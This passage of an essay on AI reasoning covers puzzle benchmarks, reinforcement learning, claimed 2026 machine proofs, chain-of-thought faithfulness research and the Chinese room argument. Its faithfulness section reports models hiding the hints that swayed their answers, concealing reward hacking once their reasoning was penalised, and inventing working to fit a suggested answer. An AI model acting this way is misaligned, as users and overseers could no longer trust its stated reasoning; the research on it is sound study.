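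The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, the chat model it came from. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and tried each puzzle size 25 times. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain size, all of them scored close to zero.

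Two further results seemed to suggest that the reasoning was an illusion. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less, although it had plenty of tokens left. And when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because devising a solution should take much more work than carrying one out.

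A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within the month. Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the tests confused limits on output with limits on reasoning, and points out that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. It attributes the models' shorter output to some awareness of their own limits, and calls for tests that can "distinguish reasoning from typing".

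The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. Apple used a three-person boat for puzzles with more than three pairs of actors and agents. Puzzles with six or more pairs are impossible with a boat that size, so a model's failure to solve them is not an error.

The objection about output is only partly right. With 15 discs, the Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move, too few to write out the solution. But the models began to fail at eight discs, where they had about 250 tokens per move, enough to write out the whole solution many times.

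However, accuracy can collapse sharply without a sudden loss of reasoning, because one illegal move spoils a solution. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 77% of puzzles with eight discs, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. This would also explain why the algorithm didn't help. The models probably knew it already, since the solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in countless textbooks, and their difficulty was carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Independent errors at a constant rate don't explain everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve.

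The river puzzle with three pairs is stronger evidence against the models. It can be solved in only 11 moves, so neither the token limit nor unsolvable puzzles can explain a failure. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not solve it, though it almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. In the river puzzles, its moves were valid only up to about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of this puzzle in training, at least in its larger versions. If so, the models' success depended more on familiarity with a puzzle than on how much reasoning it required.

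This may no longer be true of current models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, for its article *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that the Apple results were "wrong" because they came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose lab published findings similar to Apple's, thinks an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning.

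Researchers at Arizona State University tested a small model under controlled conditions and concluded, similarly to Apple, that a chain of thought copies patterns from the training data. According to Goedecke's summary of their study, the model performed worse when a problem needed slightly more steps than its training examples, or when the researchers added a meaningless token. Goedecke doubts that tests on a toy model can settle the question for full-sized ones, partly because reasoning probably requires language. The study also gave an example of a larger model contradicting itself about whether the United States was founded in a leap year. A reporter for The Decoder put the same question to GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both answered correctly.

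### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Reasoning models might do better because reinforcement learning gives them a new ability, or because it makes them use an existing one more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues raised this question in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the study found that reasoning models and the models they were trained from approach the same score as *k* grows.

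This can happen even when the two models' success rates on a single attempt differ greatly. Suppose the original model solves a problem 5% of the time and the reasoning model solves it 60% of the time. The reasoning model has a 99% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and the original model has a 96% chance in 64 attempts. On this view, training has reduced the number of attempts the model needs to find solutions it could already find by chance.

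Shojaee and colleagues confirmed part of this result. Models with and without reasoning did about equally well on the competition problems in MATH-500 when they could use the same total number of tokens. But the reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school maths exam, and further ahead on the 2025 one. Reasoning might matter more on harder problems, or fewer of the 2025 problems might have been in the training data. The second explanation is plausible because people did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse. On medium-sized puzzles, where memorised answers were less of a concern, the models without reasoning still did worse even with extra attempts.

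Also in 2025, researchers at Nvidia replied to Yue and colleagues that the training had been too short. They reported that a model trained for much longer solved some problems that the original model could not solve, no matter how many attempts it had.

The training method gives support both to the view that training only strengthens old abilities and to the view that it creates new ones. If a model makes sixteen attempts at a problem and all of them fail, every attempt has the same reward as the group's average, so the procedure has nothing to reinforce. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward can therefore only build on something the model already does occasionally. But improvements on individual steps can compound. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier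 problems raises each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model could already do every step some of the time, but it seems odd to call the result an old ability when the original model would almost never have solved the whole problem.

AlphaGo Zero started out playing random moves in Go and became stronger than any human player through reinforcement learning alone. It always had something to learn from, because every game it played against itself had a winner. A language model may fail every attempt at a math problem, so it needs a better starting point than random output.

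The number of attempts also matters in practice, because a user with 64 answers, one of them correct, still has to identify the correct one. In mathematics, a program can sometimes do this.

### The proofs of 2026

In 2026, reasoning models settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. In May, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly the same distance apart. On 19 July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard who had given the model the problem, announced the result online. Independent mathematicians have confirmed the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

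In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is intractable in general. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof contains an entirely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*.

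On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a simple formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several different checking programs.

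MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge, who posed the question, also steered the search, which began in an easier setting and moved to one where it might be possible to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

On 2 December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. The problem concerns linear operators, which transform the points of a space in a regular way. Mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space, other than the point zero, into itself. An internal Anthropic model found an operator that doesn't and gave a five-page proof.

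### What a machine-checked proof shows about understanding

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to check that the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. After that check, the proof is much better evidence than a high test score. Claude can't have memorised it, because no proof existed, and a series of nearly correct steps can't have produced it, because Lean would have rejected the result.

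The pieces of a proof could still come from memory. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the text they write to a person's mumbling to jog their memory. On this account, a model combines pieces of the many worked solutions it has seen into a plausible result. Mathematics suits this method because a proof is either right or wrong, so developers can reward the right ones and software can discard the others.

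Moshkovitz's remark is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this account. If the central construction of a proof is new, a model can't have retrieved it, although it may have assembled it from familiar parts. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, discussed such assembly in a July 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* She considers it creative to combine two unexpected ideas in a way that works, as the solution to the unit distance problem did. But the solution also reminded her of an early program that generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, from which a person had to pick the few interesting ones. She said she didn't know how many wrong paths OpenAI's model had followed or how it had identified the right one.

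These questions are about how much of the work is selection, since a model that proposed random steps and left Lean to discard the bad ones would need very little understanding. Chance alone could not produce 17 million lines of valid argument, though, because there are far too many possible steps at every point. The model must have been good at proposing promising ones, and in mathematics that ability is a large part of what people mean by understanding a problem. Bubeck also says that the model that solved the unit distance problem didn't use Lean, so not every success depends on it.

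A single forward pass of Claude certainly didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. If anything understood the whole argument, it was the model together with the text it had written, and perhaps also Lean and Alpöge.

Elgin and Sellars would ask for an explanation, and the Riemann proof offers little of one. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Romero concludes that we now know the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Mathematicians are therefore much like the person who knows that litmus paper turned red but not what acid does to it. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean proofs to claim theorems before writing them up in a form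 that others can follow.

Unlike the Riemann proof, the five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem is short enough for a specialist to read and ask why each part is there. So the length of the Riemann proof doesn't show that reasoning models can only produce arguments nobody can follow. The length may be due to the problem itself or to the approach Alpöge and Claude took.

### Failures on easy questions

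Models that can prove famous conjectures still make mistakes that surprise people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues asked how many mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign was. The best models answered almost all such questions correctly on a single attempt, but their scores fell when they had to be right every time:

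| Model | Correct on one attempt | All 16 answers in a group correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Scores inevitably fall somewhat when a single error counts as failure. If Astra's errors had been spread evenly and at random, it would have got all 16 answers right only 70% of the time. It did much better because it tended to get the same few questions wrong repeatedly and the others right every time.

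Failure on one question was a poor predictor of whether a model would fail its close variants. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any mistakes had them on only one of the four questions. We would expect a model that lacked an ability, such as counting, to fail all four. The models seem instead to have the ability, but certain details, such as one object partly hiding another, can cause them to fail.

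Models score lower on this exam than they would on a random selection of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their test models had got wrong. On the 136 questions that people also answered, they were right 90.8% of the time, slightly less often than Claude Opus 5.5 was on the full exam. That figure overstates human accuracy, since the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three out of four people could solve. People and models also struggled with different things. Across a larger set of draft questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but they found it much easier than models did to count objects or read text in a picture.

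Most of these failures are weak evidence about reasoning, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. In another 8%, which are more relevant, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false assumption in the question. Someone who understood the puzzle and had read it properly would have noticed that the usual answer no longer applied.

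De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of mistake on purpose in *Semantic Deception*. They gave four models a key in which ordinary words stood for digits and symbols, and a sum written in those words. In one case "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign, so that "what is the capital of France, answer in one word" meant 34,825 + 6,071. The correct answer was 40,896, but a model that ignored the key would say "Paris".

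GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which are not reasoning models, always recognised that they had to add. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, sometimes answered the question in the sentence or became confused. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought can strengthen misleading associations. That is possible, but V3 also wrote out steps before answering, so the test doesn't really compare answers with and without written steps. The test used only five sums for each kind of wording, and o1 and R1 were among the first reasoning models.

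### Right for the wrong reasons

Mitchell agrees that written reasoning improves results. "It works," she told Quanta. But she worries that a model can reach a right answer by a method that has little to do with the question. In one of her studies, reasoning models did well on visual puzzles meant to test abstract analogies, but partly by relying on superficial shortcuts.

She compares the problem to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. When asked for 14 + 12, it would tap its hoof 26 times. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it failed when it couldn't see the person asking or when that person didn't know the answer. Instead of adding, the horse was watching the person's face for small, unconscious signs that it had tapped enough times.

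Similarly, an AI system that did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers still did well when researchers left the diagrams out. Associations between the words of a question and its answer were enough. Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles for avoiding such errors, including running control experiments, testing new variations of a task, and studying failures as carefully as successes.

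The proofs of 2026 pass Pfungst's test better than any exam could. Nobody who asked about the Riemann hypothesis had a proof, so nobody could have given one away, and a wrong step would have failed the check however plausible it looked. Alpöge's guidance may have helped Claude a great deal, but it couldn't have included an argument that Alpöge didn't have. At least in mathematics, a trick like the horse's can't explain the models' success.

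This doesn't carry over to subjects that have no equivalent of Lean. Mitchell accepts that a system can be useful even if nobody knows how it works, and mentions AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason", because otherwise people can't tell when to trust the system. The system that answered questions without seeing the diagrams would have given the same answers if someone had changed the diagrams, and its users couldn't have known this from its original score.

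## Is the written reasoning what produces the answer?

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer, and its answers are more accurate with that text than without it. Neither fact shows that the model reached the answer the way the text describes. Researchers often use the word "faithful" in two senses. In one, the text affects the answer, so that a different text would have led to a different answer. In the other, the text accurately reports how the model reached its answer.

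Suppose a user asks for 7 × 26, and the model works out 140 + 42 = 182 in its first pass. It then writes that 7 × 20 is 140, that 7 × 6 is 42, and that the total is 182. If it would have answered 182 without writing anything, the written steps describe its calculation accurately but did not produce the answer. Now suppose the user mentions that a friend got 192. The model writes that 7 × 6 is 52, adds 140, and answers 192. The false step helped produce this answer, because the model would have answered 182 if it had written 42 instead. But a reader would take the error for a slip and not learn that it came from the friend's answer.

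*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that the prompt affect the answer only through the text. It requires the text to be sufficient, necessary and complete, and notes that these conditions are independent. A text can be necessary for the answer and still leave out something in the prompt that mattered, as in the case of the friend. A forum post, *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, reports an objection by the blogger nostalgebraist that a causal chain from question to text to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. The two versions of 7 × 26 support the objection, because the misleading text was part of such a chain and the honest text was not.

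### Tampering with the text

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influences their answers. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, such as an authority's suggested answer or a pattern in where the right option appeared. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

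*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, using a chat model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question asked what percentage of an invented population own at least four TVs, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its written reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

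They also cut the text short at various points and asked for the answer. The last two columns show how much each kind of tampering affected the answers; 0 would mean no answer changed.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Effect of cutting the text | Effect of adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
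| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the logic questions, it had a considerable effect on the answers but hardly any on the score, so it must have made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected. An accuracy gain is therefore a poor measure of how much the text affects the answers.

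Lanham and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for that model. Replacing the text with dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra tokens alone were not responsible, though some later models do gain from such filler. Rewording the text also made little difference, which suggests the model had not hidden information in its choice of words.

On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written, which may only mean that they could already answer without it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, point out that a capable model faced with a planted mistake can either give the right answer anyway, which makes its written reasoning unfaithful, or follow the mistake to a wrong answer. Most users would prefer the right answer, even with unfaithful reasoning.

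The text might also help mainly through its form. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025), Yang, Zhao and colleagues gave models different kinds of sample solutions before a set of school maths problems. The more closely a model's solutions followed the usual pattern of numbers, an operation, a result and a closing statement, the more accurate it was, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92. Yang and colleagues conclude that this structure matters more than whether each step is correct. But their least suitable samples came from unrelated tasks, such as judging statements about sport, which could easily make models both less accurate and less likely to follow the pattern. In the TV question, one wrong number changed the answer even though the pattern stayed intact.

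### Hints that go unmentioned

Anthropic ran a version of Turpin's test on reasoning models in 2025. Its researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and added one of six kinds of hint towards a particular option, such as the user's own opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. They then counted how often the chain of thought mentioned the hint in cases where it had changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omission. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

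Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted them better than its size did. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. These percentages are inexact because deciding whether a text "mentions" a hint takes judgement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

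By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that users would see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. The paper counts every case in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer, which probably includes some mistakes that the model would have made anyway. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most faithful model in Young's test, the texts diverged in 92.5% of cases. Since companies mostly hide the reasoning text, a user of such a model could easily miss a hint that the model had discussed at length.

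Written reasoning can also leave something out without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) had three small models answer each question 128 times, to estimate how often at least one of several attempts would count as faithful. With a hint from a professor, one model's rate reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts, while the other two models' rates rose more slowly and stayed below 50%. The paper concludes that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But further attempts made little difference when the hints were black squares or metadata, so this explanation covers only some cases. It also doesn't help a reader who sees only one attempt.

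A hint that the written reasoning never mentions can still affect the answer through that reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes several ways this could happen. The hint might produce an argument so bad that the same model would reject it without the hint, or it might bias many sentences slightly, so that the bias builds up without being visible in any one of them. *Thought Branches* tells these apart by having the model redo its reasoning from different points and checking where the range of final answers shifts. If the bias builds up gradually, the text affects the answer throughout, even though every sentence might look reasonable.

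Penalising a model for what it writes can make the text less informative without improving the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut, became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The proportion of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

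### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Hint tests compare a model's text with its behaviour, whereas Lindsey and colleagues compared the text with what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph showed the model getting 8 from the square root of 64, as its text implied. Suggesting a different answer in the prompt caused some second-guessing, but the model still reached the right result.

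Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers think the model guessed the answer, though their method might have missed a calculation.

They then told the model that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In its graph, the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they suggested other answers, it wrote working that led to those answers. The cosine is about 0.755, or 0.921 if the angle is in degrees, so a correct calculation would not have given 0.8.

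The experiment shows that a model can choose a reasoning step to fit a conclusion and present that step as the basis for the conclusion. But Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and the prompt was artificial. Their graphs also don't show why the model attended to the suggestion.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found signs of this kind of reasoning across several model families. By probing a model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning, they could predict when a hint would lead it to rationalise its answer.

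### When the answer is settled

If a model's answer is fixed before it starts to write, the reasoning that follows can't have produced it. Cox and colleagues tested for this in five small chat models, using yes-or-no questions such as whether a sentence about a footballer is plausible. They used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step". Given one case that would end in "yes" and one that would end in "no", the probe picked out the "yes" about 99% of the time or more for social norms and anachronisms, 81% to 96% for sport, and 69% to 88% for logical deduction. Guessing would be right half the time. Writing out the reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where the probe was least accurate. It raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65.4% to 89.6%.

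Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers replaced it with mistaken reasoning about anachronisms that argued for the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Whether the written reasoning matters therefore depends partly on what replaces it.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the models' internal activity towards the wrong answer while the models wrote their reasoning. One model then supported its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. These results show that a model's favoured answer can shape the claims it makes in support. They don't prove that the answer was fixed at the start, because the researchers applied the push at every token of the reasoning. The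 same intervention rarely changed a reasoning model's answers.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's answer from its activity at each token of the chain of thought. They used 12 tasks and two models, the open model Qwen3-32B and a smaller one that they had trained on the tasks. One task is to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. In the smaller model, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 51% after the second-to-last digit, which is about chance, and 97% after the last one. Another task is to decide whether two points in a network are connected. The probes could predict that answer only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

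On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, probes often picked up the answer within the first few tokens. This early signal was less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to answer directly, so Xu and colleagues describe it as a vague gist rather than a plan that the text merely copies out. Still, letting Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the signal was strong enough lowered its average accuracy across all tasks by only 0.03 points. The model skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the odd-or-even ones.

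So models need the written steps on some tasks but not on others, and we can partly tell which from their internal activity. Xu and colleagues link the failures without written steps to the limits of transformers. Those limits can't fully explain the failures on the odd-or-even task, because circuits of fixed depth can solve it by counting. More likely, these models didn't learn during training how to do this in one pass.

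These results are compatible with Claude's planned rhymes. A model can pick "rabbit" before it writes the line because the choice of rhyme doesn't depend on anything it has yet to work out. But to determine whether a count is odd, it must first go through the digits, either in the text or within a forward pass.

### People also misreport their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a theory about what would plausibly cause it, much as an outside observer would. Claude's explanation that it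 added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method fits that description.

People can even defend choices they didn't make. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they hadn't chosen. Similarly, the model produced the invented fact about Messi as a justification after something outside its control had changed its answer.

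A model's false account of how it reached an answer doesn't show that the process produced no knowledge. People can know something without being able to say how, as chicken-sexers do when they tell male chicks from female ones, and it would be inconsistent to demand more of a model.

The comparison with the shoppers doesn't make the models' texts any more trustworthy, and it fits them badly in two respects. The shoppers explained their choice afterwards, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. A closer parallel is thinking aloud, which Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 is more reliable than explaining oneself later. A model's text resembles thinking aloud when the model has to count digits in writing, because later passes use the counts. It may be closer to the shoppers' explanations if the model could have answered at once.

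The shoppers also seem to have been unaware of what influenced them. In Young's tests, the reasoning text usually mentioned the hint but the reply left it out, so a lack of access can't explain the omission. This is more like a student who copies a neighbour's answer and then hands in a neat derivation, which we wouldn't excuse on the grounds that people have limited insight into their own minds.

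### Does reasoning have to be in words?

Language models can carry out intermediate steps without writing them, which researchers call latent reasoning. One method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), feeds the vector from the end of one pass back in as the next input, instead of first turning it into a token as an ordinary model would. Looped transformers, which reuse their layers, also do latent reasoning. Both methods keep intermediate results as vectors, which can hold several possible lines of reasoning at once instead of committing the model to one continuation, as a token does.

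*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) represents a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. A chain of thought can do one calculation per token, so its length grows with the total number of calculations. Latent reasoning can do all the calculations at one level together, so the number of rounds grows only with the number of levels. In the puzzle about five cups, combining 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes 1,023 calculations but only ten levels. If a token can name a shuffle, a model that writes each result needs about 1,000 tokens, while a latent model needs rounds in proportion to the ten levels.

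They also proved, more generally, that for an input of length *n*, latent reasoning with about log *n* rounds can solve every problem that circuits with majority gates can solve at a depth of about log *n*, including the cups problem. A chain of log *n* tokens still can't solve anything outside TC0. The pattern repeats for (log *n*)² steps, (log *n*)³ and so on. Each time, chain of thought can solve only problems that circuits one level lower in this hierarchy can solve. Latent reasoning is therefore strictly more powerful if the levels differ, as most theorists believe they do.

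The advantage has drawbacks. Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input length, and the models that work through a network level by level need more weights as the network grows. A looped transformer also has to recompute every position in each round, while a model that writes out its reasoning can reuse stored keys and values. Xu and Sato think the waiting time is comparable, because modern processors handle large parallel calculations well.

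Written reasoning has an advantage in problems that call for random sampling. One example is estimating how many ways a map can be coloured with a given set of colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Exact counting is intractable for many problems of this kind, but random sampling can sometimes give a good estimate. A chain of thought can carry out such a procedure because the software draws each token at random, and Xu and Sato proved that in some cases deterministic latent reasoning can't match it. The advantage comes from the random draws, though, so a latent model with its own source of randomness might well share it.

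These proofs don't require the steps to be in a language. Xu and Sato cite an earlier result that a looped transformer can do anything a chain of thought without random sampling can, in the same number of steps. If deliberation means working through a problem in stages and using each result in the next, it can happen without words, and some of it can happen before a model produces its first token. By that definition, the main difference between a looped model such as Ouro-Thinking and a model that writes out its reasoning is where they store their results.

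Reasoning in words still has practical advantages over purely latent reasoning. Human writing contains many worked solutions for a model to learn from, whereas nobody has a collection of correct intermediate vectors. Turning a result into a token also removes small errors from it. People can read a chain of thought, though they can't always trust it. Lanham's tests would be impossible with no sentences to cut or corrupt, and researchers would have to rely on probes and interventions inside the model.

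## Can a system trained on text understand at all, however many passes it makes?

Some philosophers and linguists think a model trained on text understands nothing, whether it answers at once or reasons for an hour. The best-known arguments for this view come from the philosopher John Searle and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) started from a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people would infer that he didn't. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI concluded that the program literally understood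 the story.

Searle tested this by imagining himself doing the program's work. He knows no Chinese. In a locked room, he receives three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back, and eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories. The people outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English. In the Chinese case he does everything a computer would do, so he concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand the story either.

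Searle's Chinese room argument denies that computers understand at all, which is a different objection from saying that models only approximate. Searle says that he understands English, French less well, German still less and Chinese not at all, and he puts the computer's understanding at zero. He applies the argument to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena", which includes reasoning models, so more computation wouldn't help. In the room, a chain of thought would be notes in Chinese that he writes and later consults without understanding them. Anyone who uses the Chinese room to deny that a model understands when it answers directly therefore has to deny that a reasoning model understands, even one that proved the Riemann hypothesis.

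Searle thinks understanding depends on what the brain's physical processes can cause, and that a program alone can't supply this. He doesn't limit understanding to living things. He calls the brain a machine, and he allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds.

### Could the whole room understand?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and this larger system understands Chinese. The suggestion that Claude understood the Riemann proof only together with the text it had written is the same kind of claim. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

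In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy replied with the story of Jekyll and Hyde, who share one body. Suppose Mr Hyde carries out in his head a process that can hold a conversation in Chinese, and we call that process Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy thinks Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

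Searle had considered a similar idea and objected that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. He also thought that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand.

Memorising the rules doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese, because a part can do things that the whole can't. A PC can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console can play games that the PC's own operating system can't open, even though it runs entirely inside the PC. This shows only that the memorised system could understand Chinese when the person who memorised it doesn't. Searle says the systems reply simply assumes that the system understands, which is a fair criticism if the only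 evidence is that the answers are good.

The Chinese room is also persuasive partly because we picture a clerk with a rule book of manageable size. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. At one operation per second, the clerk would need more than 4,000 years per token. This is a reason to be wary of our intuitions about the room, though it doesn't refute an argument about what is possible in principle.

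### Learned maps of meaning

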